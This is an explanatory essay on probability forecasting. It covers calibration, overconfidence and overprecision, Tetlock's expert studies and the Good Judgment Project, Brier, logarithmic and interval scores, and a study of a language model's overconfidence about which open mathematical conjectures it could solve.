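# Calibrated forecasts and overconfident predictions by experts

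## Four ways in which a forecast can be exact

A probability forecast is a statement about the future together with a number for how likely the forecaster thinks it is. Meteorologists issue such forecasts for rain every day and check them against the weather. Political analysts, economists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also make public predictions, but often without numbers, and often nobody checks the results. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tried to extend the meteorologists' practice to other fields. They ask how often a forecaster was right and whether the forecaster's confidence matched that record. A forecaster is well calibrated when stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability occur. A forecaster who gives predictions a 90% probability but is right 70% of the time is overconfident.

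A forecast can be exact without being overconfident, though the two are easily confused. This invented example is exact in four ways: "There is a 93% chance that an AI system will do X between March and June 2028, first at laboratory L." The probability is given to the nearest percentage point, where most people would say "about 90%". It is also extreme, close to 100%. The date range is narrow, at four months. The prediction is detailed, naming the place as well as the event. A critic who calls the forecast "too precise" may mean any of these, and would need different evidence for each.

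Fineness is the size of the steps in which someone states a probability. For example, 12% is finer than "about 10%", which is finer than "unlikely". "There is a 37% chance that the government falls this year" is a fine forecast but otherwise a modest one, since it names no month or cause and leaves both outcomes wide open. Critics could object that nobody can tell a 37% chance from a 40% chance, so the last digit carries no information. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a "congruence principle" that defenders of coarse scales appeal to, which is that people should state probabilities as finely as they can justify and no more finely. Researchers can test how fine that is by rounding a forecaster's numbers and seeing whether accuracy suffers. But even a digit that carries no information does little harm. A forecaster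 who says 37% when 40% would have been right is off by three points. She may mislead listeners about how much work went into the number, but that hardly makes her overconfident.

Extremity is how close the probability lies to 0 or 1. "X will almost certainly happen this century" is extreme, and it is also coarse, loosely dated and bare of detail. Here the complaint is that events of this sort fail to happen more often than the forecaster allows, which is overconfidence in the plainest sense. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts of world events by volunteers. In 7.8% of them the forecaster declared complete certainty, and those forecasts came true 84% of the time. Forecasts at 95% came true 90% of the time. So the round figure of 100% was sixteen points off and the 95% only five. (The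 competition's sponsor had picked its questions for difficulty, so certainty was seldom in order to begin with.)

With dates and quantities, forecasters can state a range, meaning an interval with a probability attached, such as "80% likely between 2027 and 2038". A narrow range can still be a modest claim if its probability is low, as in "There is perhaps one chance in ten that X happens between March and June 2028". The risk of overconfidence arises when a forecaster gives a narrow range a high probability. This can be checked with the hit rate, which is the share of a forecaster's ranges that turn out to contain the true value. Of a hundred ranges stated at 80%, about eighty should contain it. If only fifty do, the ranges were too narrow. Psychologists call this fault overprecision, which means being surer of an answer than one's accuracy warrants. Ranges can also be too wide to be useful.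 Someone who answers every question about dates with "between now and the year 3000" will have a high hit rate but provide almost no information.

That leaves detail. "I'd say one chance in five that L gets there first, some time in the 2030s, with a system it trained on chips of its own design" is detailed, but the number is round and far from certainty, and the dates are loose. What can go wrong here is a matter of arithmetic, because every added condition can only lower the probability of the whole. Molly Hickman, an analyst at the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a worked case. Hickman, in *How Not To Predict The Future* (2024), took a chain of six conditions that a report by Joe Carlsmith had set out for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. She gave the first condition 80%, and each later one between 55% and 95% on the assumption that the earlier ones held. No single step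 looks unlikely. The product is 16.1%. (The tenth of a percentage point is fineness again, and comes out of the multiplication.)

The same arithmetic applies to the invented sentence, which comes true only if X happens by June 2028, X does not happen before March, and L is first. If a forecaster is 80% sure of each condition, given that the earlier ones hold, the probability of all three is about 51%. To reach 93%, she would have to be nearly 98% sure of each. Any one of the four kinds of exactness may be easy to defend alone, but few people know enough about anything two years away to justify a high probability for a detailed event in a narrow window.

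Precision, accuracy and confidence are also different things. Precision is how exact a forecast is, accuracy is how close it came to what happened, and confidence is how sure the forecaster is. Suppose one economist predicts inflation of 3.4% next year, another predicts "between 2% and 5%", and the figure comes in at 4.1%. The first economist was more precise and less accurate. Neither said how confident they were. If the first had added that she saw only a one-in-five chance of being within half a point, her forecast would have been precise but unconfident, and missing by 0.7 points would not have counted against her.

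Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. Moore and colleagues imagine a city where it rains on half of all days, and a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 50% every morning. His forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. He lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

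### Why "it may well happen" cannot be wrong

A forecaster who says that something "may well happen" can claim to have been right whether or not it happens. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. Stronger words are not much more precise. Hickman reports that when 23 NATO analysts turned such phrases into numbers, "probable" meant 30% to one and 80% to another.

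Vague wording can matter a good deal. In 1961 President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff to assess the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. According to Mellers and colleagues, the chiefs put the odds of success at roughly 30% and wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author later said they had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took it as more hopeful. It is hard to say afterwards whether the forecast was bad. The invasion failed, as the chiefs would have expected at 30%, but on Kennedy's apparent reading they were badly wrong.

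Forecasters can also avoid being proved wrong by being vague about time. Tetlock and colleagues list two defences that forecasters use when events go against them: the event almost happened, or it will still happen. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) found that some supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq held that the predicted weapons would still turn up, while others held that they had gone to Syria. A deadline prevents forecasters from saying that the event will still happen, but they can still say that it almost did.

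A number does not make a single forecast refutable. If a forecaster gives X a 93% chance of happening by June 2028 and it doesn't happen, she can answer that she allowed a 7% chance of that. But readers can group this forecast with her others near 93%, and if a third of them fail to come true, she has no good answer left. They can't do this with a forecast that X "may well" happen, because nobody knows which group it belongs in. The event must also be defined tightly enough for opponents to agree on whether it occurred. A forecast therefore needs some exactness to be checkable, and avoiding that exactness does not show humility.

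### Tetlock's study of political experts

In 1984 Philip Tetlock, a psychologist then at Berkeley, began collecting checkable forecasts from political experts. The study ran until 2004, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. It covered 284 people who made their living analysing political and economic trends. The number of predictions is given as either about 28,000 or 82,361. Both figures probably describe the same material, since each question called for a probability for each of three possible outcomes.

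Collins summarises the method in *Expert Political Judgment*. A question might ask whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Another might ask whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The expert divided ten points among the three outcomes. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination, and compared them with the scores from giving every outcome a one-in-three chance. Many later newspaper articles called this baseline the "dart-throwing chimpanzee".

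The experts barely beat chance. They did better than Berkeley undergraduates, but neither years of experience nor forecasting in their own field made them noticeably more accurate. Collins adds in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that simple rules that projected the recent past forward did better than the experts. According to one review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with the journalist Dan Gardner, about 15% of the events to which experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not.

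Style of thinking did separate better experts from worse ones. Using Isaiah Berlin's labels, Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, from "foxes", who draw on many small things and distrust grand theories. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. They also learned more from surprises. Tetlock estimated that after an unexpected result, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs about 19%.

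The popular claim that experts know no more than chimpanzees overstates the data. Tetlock and Gardner point out in *Superforecasting* (2015) that experts beat chance most easily on questions about the coming year, and that their accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years. The choice of questions also matters, since anyone will do badly if the questions are hard enough. And Tetlock did not design the study to bring out people's best. He offered no prize for accuracy, and wary professionals took part only because he promised them anonymity.

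### The Good Judgment Project

The next test, a series of forecasting tournaments held from 2011 to 2015, did reward accuracy. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the tournaments. Five university-based teams had to submit probabilities every morning on the same questions, about 500 in all over four years. The questions covered topics such as leadership changes, treaties, oil prices and clashes at sea, and most had a time horizon of one month to one year. IARPA tried to leave out events with a chance below 10% or above 90%, which it considered too easy. It ranked the teams by Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better.

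Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and blogs, and more than 20,000 people took part over the years. The volunteers were not representative of the public; of the 2,860 forecasters whom Moore and colleagues studied, 83% were men and 26% held doctorates. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about fifteen, and to receive either an hour's training in probability or none. Participants could revise their forecasts as often as they liked until a question closed.

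The project's combined forecasts beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. Individual forecasters were also well calibrated. On average, they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time. These results don't establish that laypeople forecast better than experts, because the 2005 study used different questions covering longer periods and, as Hickman notes, never compared its experts with the tournament's best amateurs. Tetlock and Gardner do say that the project outperformed professional analysts with access to classified data, but Hickman reports a dispute over whether that gap comes from skill or from the way researchers combined the forecasts.

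The term "superforecaster" comes from this project. At the end of each tournament year, the researchers put the most accurate 2% of their forecasters together in elite teams. Sceptics they consulted expected little of this, because some of the thousands of forecasters would have scored well by luck and would fall back towards the average the following year. The superforecasters did not fall back, and in the second year five teams of twelve beat the accuracy targets that IARPA had set for the fourth year. Skill therefore explains a good part of their record, though Tetlock and colleagues left open how much the label and the company of other strong forecasters had helped. The title is evidence of skill only at judging world events some months ahead, up to perhaps a year and a half, since nobody has earned it by forecasting decades ahead.

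Tetlock's two projects cover some of the four kinds of exactness better than others. In the 2005 study, the question fixed the event and the date, and the ten-point scale fixed how finely experts could answer, so they could go wrong mainly by being too extreme. In the tournaments, forecasters chose how finely to answer as well as how extreme to be. We can't learn much from either project about people who choose their own dates and supply their own details, as experts do when they speak in public.

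Tetlock and Gardner themselves gave no time frame in 2015, when they wrote that forecasting by computers at the level of superforecasters was "a long way off". *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports the latest scores from ForecastBench, a comparison run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. The typical superforecaster gets 68.9 and the best specialised AI forecasters 68.8, on a scale where answering 50% to everything earns 50. The comparison is shaky, since the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering newer ones. But even if it holds, nobody can mark the 2015 statement right or wrong, because Tetlock and Gardner never said how many years they meant.

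## How scoring tells earned confidence from overconfidence

Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the best-known score for probability forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In it, he complained that forecasters often find it easier to work out what will earn a good score than to work out the weather, and may then forecast something they don't believe. He wanted a score that would give them no reason to do this.

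His solution was to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. A 70% forecast of rain costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The Brier score is the average of these losses, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25. (Brier himself added the gap for "rain" to the gap for "no rain", which doubles every score. Some tournaments still use his scale, so it is worth checking which one a published figure is on.)

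The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave the actual outcome 70% loses 0.36, one who gave it 10% loses 2.30, and one who gave it 1% loses 4.61. A forecaster who gave it 0% has an infinite loss, and their average stays infinite however well they forecast later. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

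Under both rules a forecaster does best, on average, by saying what she believes. Suppose she thinks an event has probability p and announces q. She expects to lose (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, shows that this adds up to

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if q equals p. Under the logarithmic score, her expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Raising q slightly lowers the first part of this loss at a rate of p/q and raises the second at a rate of (1 − p)/(1 − q). The two rates are equal only when q equals p, which minimizes her expected loss. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected Brier loss is 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 90% and 0.30 if she says 100%. The corresponding logarithmic losses are 0.61, 0.76 and infinity.

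Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting what they believe, and "strictly proper" if every other report has a higher expected loss. A rule that used the plain gap between forecast and outcome, instead of the squared gap, would not be proper. Someone who believed 70% would expect to lose 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by saying 100%, so forecasters would learn to exaggerate.

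Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, found that improper scoring rules rewarded overconfidence in real weather forecasts. They took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model from different starting data. The runs were too similar, with typical errors about one and a half times as large as the spread among them. Gneiting and Raftery then looked for the number by which to multiply the spread to get the best score. It was between 1.6 and 2.4 under four proper rules, but 0.05 and 0.02 under two improper ones. Following the improper rules would have shrunk the ranges of already overconfident forecasts almost to a point.

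### Three forecasters and a hundred events

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities for the same 100 events, of which 30 happen. A says 30% every time. B says 90% for 20 of the events, of which 18 happen, and 15% for the other 80, of which 12 happen. C sorts the events as B does, but says 100% instead of 90% and 0% instead of 15%.

A and B are perfectly calibrated. C is overconfident, because two of the twenty events he called certain did not happen and twelve of the eighty he called impossible did. But C's Brier score is 0.14, much better than A's 0.21 and only slightly worse than B's 0.12.

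To see why, we can split the Brier score into parts, as meteorologists do:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

We compute the parts by first grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Miscalibration is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and how often its events happened, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between how often a group's events happened and how often events happened overall, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty depends only on the share r of events that happened. It equals r(1 − r), which here is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

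| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.14 | infinite |

B separated 20 events, 90% of which happened, from 80 events, 15% of which happened. Since 30% happened overall, B's discrimination score is 0.2 × 0.6² + 0.8 × 0.15² = 0.09. C separated the events in the same way and gets the same discrimination score, but his false certainty in forecasting 100% and 0% adds a penalty of 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.15² = 0.02.

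So A's perfect calibration is of little use, like that of the weather forecaster who says 50% every morning. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. C's fault is also easier to correct than A's. Someone who knows C's record can read his "100%" as 90% and his "0%" as 15%, which gives B's forecasts. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out more generally that statistical correction can repair calibration but can't add discrimination.

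Recalibration works less well in practice than it appears to on past forecasts, because the correction comes from the same outcomes it then "predicts". *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that splitting up the score of a finite record exaggerates what recalibration could achieve. In an extreme case, a forecaster might give a different probability to each of a hundred events. Grouping the forecasts by probability then puts one event in each group. Since that event either happened or didn't, the "recalibrated" forecasts are perfect whether or not she knew anything.

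How much C's certainty matters depends on the scoring rule. He ranks last under the logarithmic score. If he had said 99% and 1% instead, his logarithmic score would be 0.65, worse than A's 0.61. With 98% and 2%, it would be 0.57, and he would beat A. His Brier score would barely change, from 0.137 to 0.135. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so choosing a rule also means deciding which mistakes matter most.

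One way to choose between the Brier score and the logarithmic score is to consider who will act on the forecasts. Each person has some probability at which acting becomes worthwhile, perhaps 30% for carrying an umbrella and a fraction of 1% for evacuating a town below a dam. The Brier score gives equal weight to all such thresholds, as Gneiting and Raftery explain, while the logarithmic score gives far more weight to those near 0 and 1. If nobody would act differently at 98% than at 100%, C's certainty is a small fault. But a forecast of 0% for something that happens 15% of the time would be disastrous for the people below the dam, because they would have no reason to evacuate.

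The Brier score is fairly lenient towards false certainty. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were right in 84% of the forecasts they called certain, so their average penalty on those forecasts was 0.16. If they had said 84% instead, it would have been 0.13. The logarithmic score would have given an infinite penalty to anyone who was wrong even once when certain.

Scores on different sets of questions are also hard to compare because of the uncertainty term. In a desert where it rains one day in fifty, a forecaster with no skill can say 2% every morning and get a Brier score of about 0.02, far better than B's. Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing scores directly only when the forecasters faced exactly the same questions.

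### Scoring a range

A forecaster can get the right hit rate without telling us anything, by making eight of her ten 80% ranges a thousand years long and the other two a day long. The interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery recommend, therefore takes account of width as well. For a range that should contain the true value with probability 1 − α, the loss is

width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

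For an 80% range, α is 0.2 and the multiplier is 10, so a miss by one year costs as much as ten years of extra width. Here are the losses for two 80% ranges for the year of some event:

| Event happens in | Range 2027–2029 | Range 2026–2038 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 | 12 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 |
| 2031 | 22 | 12 |

The narrow range scores much better than the wide one if it is right, the same if the event comes a year late, and worse if the event comes later than that. Whether it was a good bet depends on how often such ranges miss and by how much. Suppose a forecaster habitually gives two-year ranges, and the wide ranges would always have contained the answer, for a loss of 12 each time. If one outcome in five falls outside her narrow ranges, by three years on average, her average loss is 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8, and her confidence is justified. If half fall outside by the same distance, her average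 loss is 17, and she should have given the wide ranges.

The multiplier rewards the forecaster for reporting her range honestly. Moving the upper end out by a year always adds one point to the penalty, but removes 2/α points if the outcome lies beyond it. This improves her expected score as long as the chance of an outcome beyond the upper end is more than α/2, which is 10% for an 80% range. The same goes for the lower end. So she does best with an 80% range when she believes the outcome has a 10% chance of falling above it and a 10% chance of falling below it.

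Judging ranges only by their hit rate and average width can favor the wrong method, because the ranges may be narrow in the wrong places. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a process whose next value is sometimes easy to predict and sometimes hard, and compared three ways of making 95% ranges over 100,000 forecasts. All three had hit rates within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. One method had the narrowest ranges on average (3.79, against 4.00 for the next) but a worse interval score, 10.64 against 9.55. It narrowed its ranges, in the end to a single point, just when the next value was hardest to predict.

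Forecasts of dates are also hard to score because the event may not have happened yet. If 2031 ends without it, the loss on the range 2027–2029 is already at least 32 and grows by ten with each further year of waiting. The final loss can't be known until the event happens, and if it never does, there won't be one. Statisticians have devised special scores for such incomplete records, but Waghmare and Ziegel report that several of them are improper.

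### How much a record can prove

One miss at 90% is only weak evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated forecaster misses one in ten such forecasts. A forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time misses three times as often, so one miss triples the odds that a forecaster is overconfident in this way rather than calibrated. A reader who started out thinking there was a one in four chance of that should now think the chance is about even. One miss at 99.9% would be much stronger evidence, since a calibrated forecaster misses only one in a thousand of those.

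If a calibrated forecaster gives twenty independent 90% ranges, we expect 18 of them to contain the true value. She would get 16 or fewer about 13% of the time, so a record of 16 is only weak evidence of overconfidence. She would get 14 or fewer about 1% of the time, so overconfidence is the better explanation for a record of 14, unless we picked her out of a hundred forecasters because her record looked bad. Among a hundred calibrated forecasters, we should expect about one record that bad by chance.

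A decent record is weaker evidence in her favour than it may seem. A forecaster whose 90% ranges really contain the true value 80% of the time is clearly overconfident, but the chance that he gets 14 or fewer out of twenty is only about 20%. Most of the time, a test of that size won't catch him. (Experts' actual hit rates are often much worse than 80%, which makes them easier to catch.)

These figures assume that the forecasts are independent, and they often aren't. An economist who gives ranges for growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates may miss all four because of one war. Suppose her twenty ranges come in five groups of four, and the ranges in each group succeed or fail together. She then gets 14 or fewer right whenever at least two groups fail, which happens about 8% of the time even if she is calibrated. If all twenty depend on a single assumption, she has a 10% chance of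 getting none right. Twenty forecasts that depend on the same assumption provide little more evidence about her calibration than one forecast does, even when they all come true.

Luck also makes it hard to compare forecasters. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions in which he knew the true probabilities. In 78% of tournaments, a contestant whose probabilities were always ten percentage points off, up or down at random, beat one who was fifteen points off. But when he entered 300 contestants, with errors from zero to thirty points, the very best never won, and the winner most often ranked around hundredth in accuracy.

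Aldous's explanation is easiest to follow if every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% a hundred times and always ends up with a total loss of 25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random expects a total of 26, but luck moves this by about a point either way, so he beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. With hundreds of such contestants, somebody will do much better than 25. Aldous admits that his model is unrealistic in places. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to err in the same direction. Also, once he removed the near-perfect contestants, the better ones among the rest won more often. His result is a reason not to read much into a single victory. It applies less to the superforecasters, who stayed ahead on new questions the following year.

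Proper scoring rules make honest forecasts the best choice for someone who wants a low expected loss. But a contestant who cares only about coming first may do better by misstating her beliefs, because safe, accurate forecasts rarely win a large tournament.

### A language model's confidence on open conjectures

A recent study gives a real case that resembles C's, but with much worse calibration. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then spent about three weeks trying to prove or disprove them. The researchers excluded 13 entries, mostly because someone had already solved them or the question was badly posed. They had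 the proofs for the rest checked by computer, although some assume geometric facts without proving them.

The model's average stated probability on the remaining 87 problems was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It found nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. Splitting the score using the study's five probability bands gives a miscalibration of about 0.27, a discrimination of about 0.01 and an uncertainty of about 0.09. So nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from overconfidence. The study's design probably caused some of that overconfidence, since choosing problems that look solvable tends to select ones whose difficulty the model has underestimated.

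The model did tend to give higher probabilities to easier problems. It solved four of the 17 problems that it put at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that mathematicians could use the numbers to decide what to try first, but shouldn't take them literally.

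The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger than the evidence for useful ranking. Five of the nine solutions came from just two families of related problems, so they count for less than five separate successes. When the researchers allowed for such links, the 95% range for the 71% figure ran from 41% to 91%, which includes pure guessing. They also can't rule out that the model worked harder on the problems it had rated highly. Neither the links nor the uneven effort could explain a gap as large as the one between 54 and nine, since most of the problems were unrelated.

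## Why experts' ranges are too narrow

The language model in that study overstated how many problems it would solve. A forecaster whose ranges are too narrow makes a different mistake, and she can make it even if she has a low opinion of her own ability. For example, a student might leave a ten-question exam 90% sure that she got between two and four answers right, when she got eight. She underestimated her score and was still much too sure of her estimate.

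Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three faults that researchers had all called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, overplacement is ranking yourself too high among other people, and overprecision is being too sure of your beliefs. People can have one fault without the others. On hard tasks, they tend to overestimate their own scores but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their scores but wrongly believe they did better than others.

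Moore and Healy explain this reversal by a lack of information. For example, a quiz taker might expect to get five out of ten but get two. She has a rough sense that it went badly, but she allows for being wrong and guesses three. She knows even less about how the other participants did, so she guesses four for them. If they also got two, she has overestimated her own score and still placed herself below people who did no better.

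Overprecision is more persistent than the other two faults, and even people who are modest about their expertise can show it. In the second year of the geopolitical tournament, Moore and colleagues asked volunteers to rank their expertise on each question against that of the other forecasters, from 1 (the bottom fifth) to 5 (the top fifth). The average answer was 2.44, when an accurate group would have averaged 3. These forecasters underrated their expertise but were still slightly overconfident in their forecasts.

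### Hit rates of experts and novices

Researchers usually measure overprecision by asking people for 90% ranges. These ranges typically contain the true value between 30% and 60% of the time (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008, *Overconfidence in interval estimates*). Pleading with people to widen their ranges has helped only modestly. The decision theorists Alpert and Raiffa begged their subjects to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", meaning to move the ends of their ranges further apart (quoted in Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023, *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*).

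Many of these experiments asked students about things they had no reason to know, such as how long an Asian elephant is pregnant. We might hope that experts do better in their own fields. The first five rows of this table show results that McKenzie and colleagues obtained or reviewed. The last two come from *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*

| Who gave the ranges | Stated probability | Hit rate |
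|---|---|---|
| Professionals in advertising, oil, money management and other fields | 90% or 95% | typically 40–60% |
| Currency experts and well-informed amateurs, on exchange rates | 90% | 40–56% |
| IT professionals and students, on percentages in their own area | 90% | 44% |
| The same people, on percentages in each other's area | 90% | 41% |
| Auditors, on account balances, after detailed training | 98% | 93% |
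| Experts, on COVID-19 | 75% | 46% |
| Laypeople, on COVID-19 | 75% | 12% |

The third and fourth rows come from McKenzie and colleagues' own experiment, which had 43 IT professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone answered the same 40 questions, half about the IT industry (what percentage of American households had an internet connection?) and half about the university (what percentage of its students came from San Diego?). Each group was expert on one half and novice on the other, so differences in age or education between the groups could not be mistaken for effects of expertise. The researchers told participants to expect about four misses in 40, but participants missed about 24.

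On the questions that asked for a percentage, experts and novices had almost the same hit rate. McKenzie and colleagues measured the width of each range and its error, the distance between its midpoint and the true value, adapting both measures from earlier work by Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster. Experts had smaller errors, which should have raised their hit rate, but they also gave narrower ranges, which lowered it again.

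A range contains the true value when its midpoint is off by no more than half the range's width, so the hit rate depends on how large the errors are relative to the widths. Suppose a novice's midpoints are typically off by 20 percentage points and his ranges are 22 points wide, while an expert's midpoints are typically off by 10 points and her ranges are 11 points wide. They will have the same hit rate. If the expert had kept the novice's width, and errors followed a bell curve, her hit rate would have been about 72% instead of 41%. In effect, the experts used their extra knowledge to narrow their ranges rather than to raise their hit rate.

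Someone planning a budget would rather have the experts' ranges than the novices', and the experts' ranges would also get a better interval score, since they are narrower and miss by less. The experts knew enough to justify giving narrower ranges than the novices did. But the novices' ranges were far too narrow, and the experts' were too narrow in the same proportion. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the experts would have had to make their ranges nearly three times as wide to contain the truth 90% of the time.

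The evidence that expertise doesn't help calibration is weaker than the evidence that experts are overconfident. On the questions that asked for quantities instead of percentages, experts' ranges were no narrower than novices', and their hit rate was higher, at 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled to give wide enough ranges for the IT industry, where the true values averaged over 27 billion. In the COVID-19 study the experts did much better than laypeople, though their 75% ranges contained only 1.82 of the four outcomes on average. The size of a pandemic can also vary enormously, so the same explanation may apply. (All four outcomes concerned one pandemic, so a person who misjudged its course could easily miss several at once.)

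McKenzie and colleagues described the percentage questions to another 136 students and asked them to predict the results. The students guessed that experts' 90% ranges would have a hit rate of about 75%, and novices' about 48%. Their guess was roughly right for novices but far too high for experts. However, they correctly predicted that experts would give narrower ranges with more accurate midpoints.

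### Failing to allow for one's own ignorance

Soll and colleagues asked people about quantities that vary, such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. Commutes differ from person to person, and most people don't know exactly how commutes in Philadelphia are distributed. A good range has to be wide enough to account for both sources of uncertainty.

Suppose the length of a certain kind of building project varies around its average with a standard deviation of ten months. A forecaster who knew the average exactly could give an 80% range of about 13 months either side of it. If her estimate of the average also has a standard deviation of ten months, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 months, and her range should extend 18 months either side. If she gives the 13-month range anyway, it will contain the actual length about 64% of the time.

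She might give the narrower range because she thinks projects vary less than they do, or because she thinks she knows the average better than she does. She might also be right about both but not realise that her uncertainty about the average should widen the range. Soll and colleagues ran three experiments to find out which of these mistakes people make.

In one study, 594 people online estimated the probability of each of several ranges, such as different commute lengths, for five topics in American cities. On average, their distributions were almost as spread out as the real ones. That spread would have been right if they had known the real distributions perfectly. They didn't, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about ten percentage points on average. Some participants also learned the true median, which made them more accurate but no more confident, so they were less overconfident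 than the rest. The spread of people's answers seemed to have little to do with how much they knew.

Reminding people of their ignorance may not widen their ranges. In the second experiment, the researchers told some of the 672 participants which bin was the most common for the first three questions, and then announced that they would stop giving this help. If people were overconfident because they weren't thinking about their ignorance, losing the help should have made them spread their probabilities more widely, but it had no measurable effect.

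The third experiment isolates the mistake. Half of the 960 participants estimated what share of a city's people fell into the most common of five categories, "whichever category that happens to be". The other half picked the category they thought was most common and estimated the chance that a random person would be in it. The second group's estimates should be lower, because they might have picked the wrong category. Suppose 40% of people are in the most common category, and you are 70% sure you picked it. If your category holds 20% of people when you are wrong, the chance that a random person is in your category is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%.

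In fact, the average answers were almost the same:

| | Average answer | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in the most common category | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Chance that a random person is in the category you picked | 41.0% | 28.0% |

People had a good idea of how concentrated the real distributions were, but their probabilities were off by 13 points because they didn't allow enough for the chance that they had picked the wrong category. People who said they were unsure of their pick had lowered their probabilities. But those who were very sure gave higher probabilities than equally confident people gave for the share itself. This can't be justified, because certainty about the category could at most make the two equal. Soll and colleagues conclude that people average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them.

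This is the best tested of the proposed causes, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. For this mistake alone to lower the hit rate of 90% ranges to 50%, the forecaster's uncertainty about the average would have to be more than twice as large as the natural variation. The explanation also applies less clearly to questions such as the year of Mozart's birth, which have no natural variation to confuse with one's ignorance. The participants were ordinary people earning small bonuses, and Soll and colleagues leave open whether experts who assess risks for a living make the same mistake.

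### Anchoring and the wish to be informative

Another suspected cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from a first figure and adjust too little. A forecaster who first thinks "about 2032" might extend the range too few years in each direction. The evidence is indirect. Soll and colleagues told some people the true median, which in effect gave them an anchor, and those people's distributions did not become more concentrated around it. But the others may have already anchored on their own guesses, in which case we wouldn't expect a difference.

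*Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* describes an experiment in which people estimated each quantity twice, giving a 90% range each time. Some were asked to "consider the opposite", a technique meant to reduce anchoring on the first answer. If anchoring were the main problem, this should have widened the second range or moved it towards the truth. In every condition, the second ranges contained the true value between 30.5% and 34.8% of the time on average, about as often as the first ranges. This is some evidence against anchoring as the main problem, unless the technique failed to reduce it.

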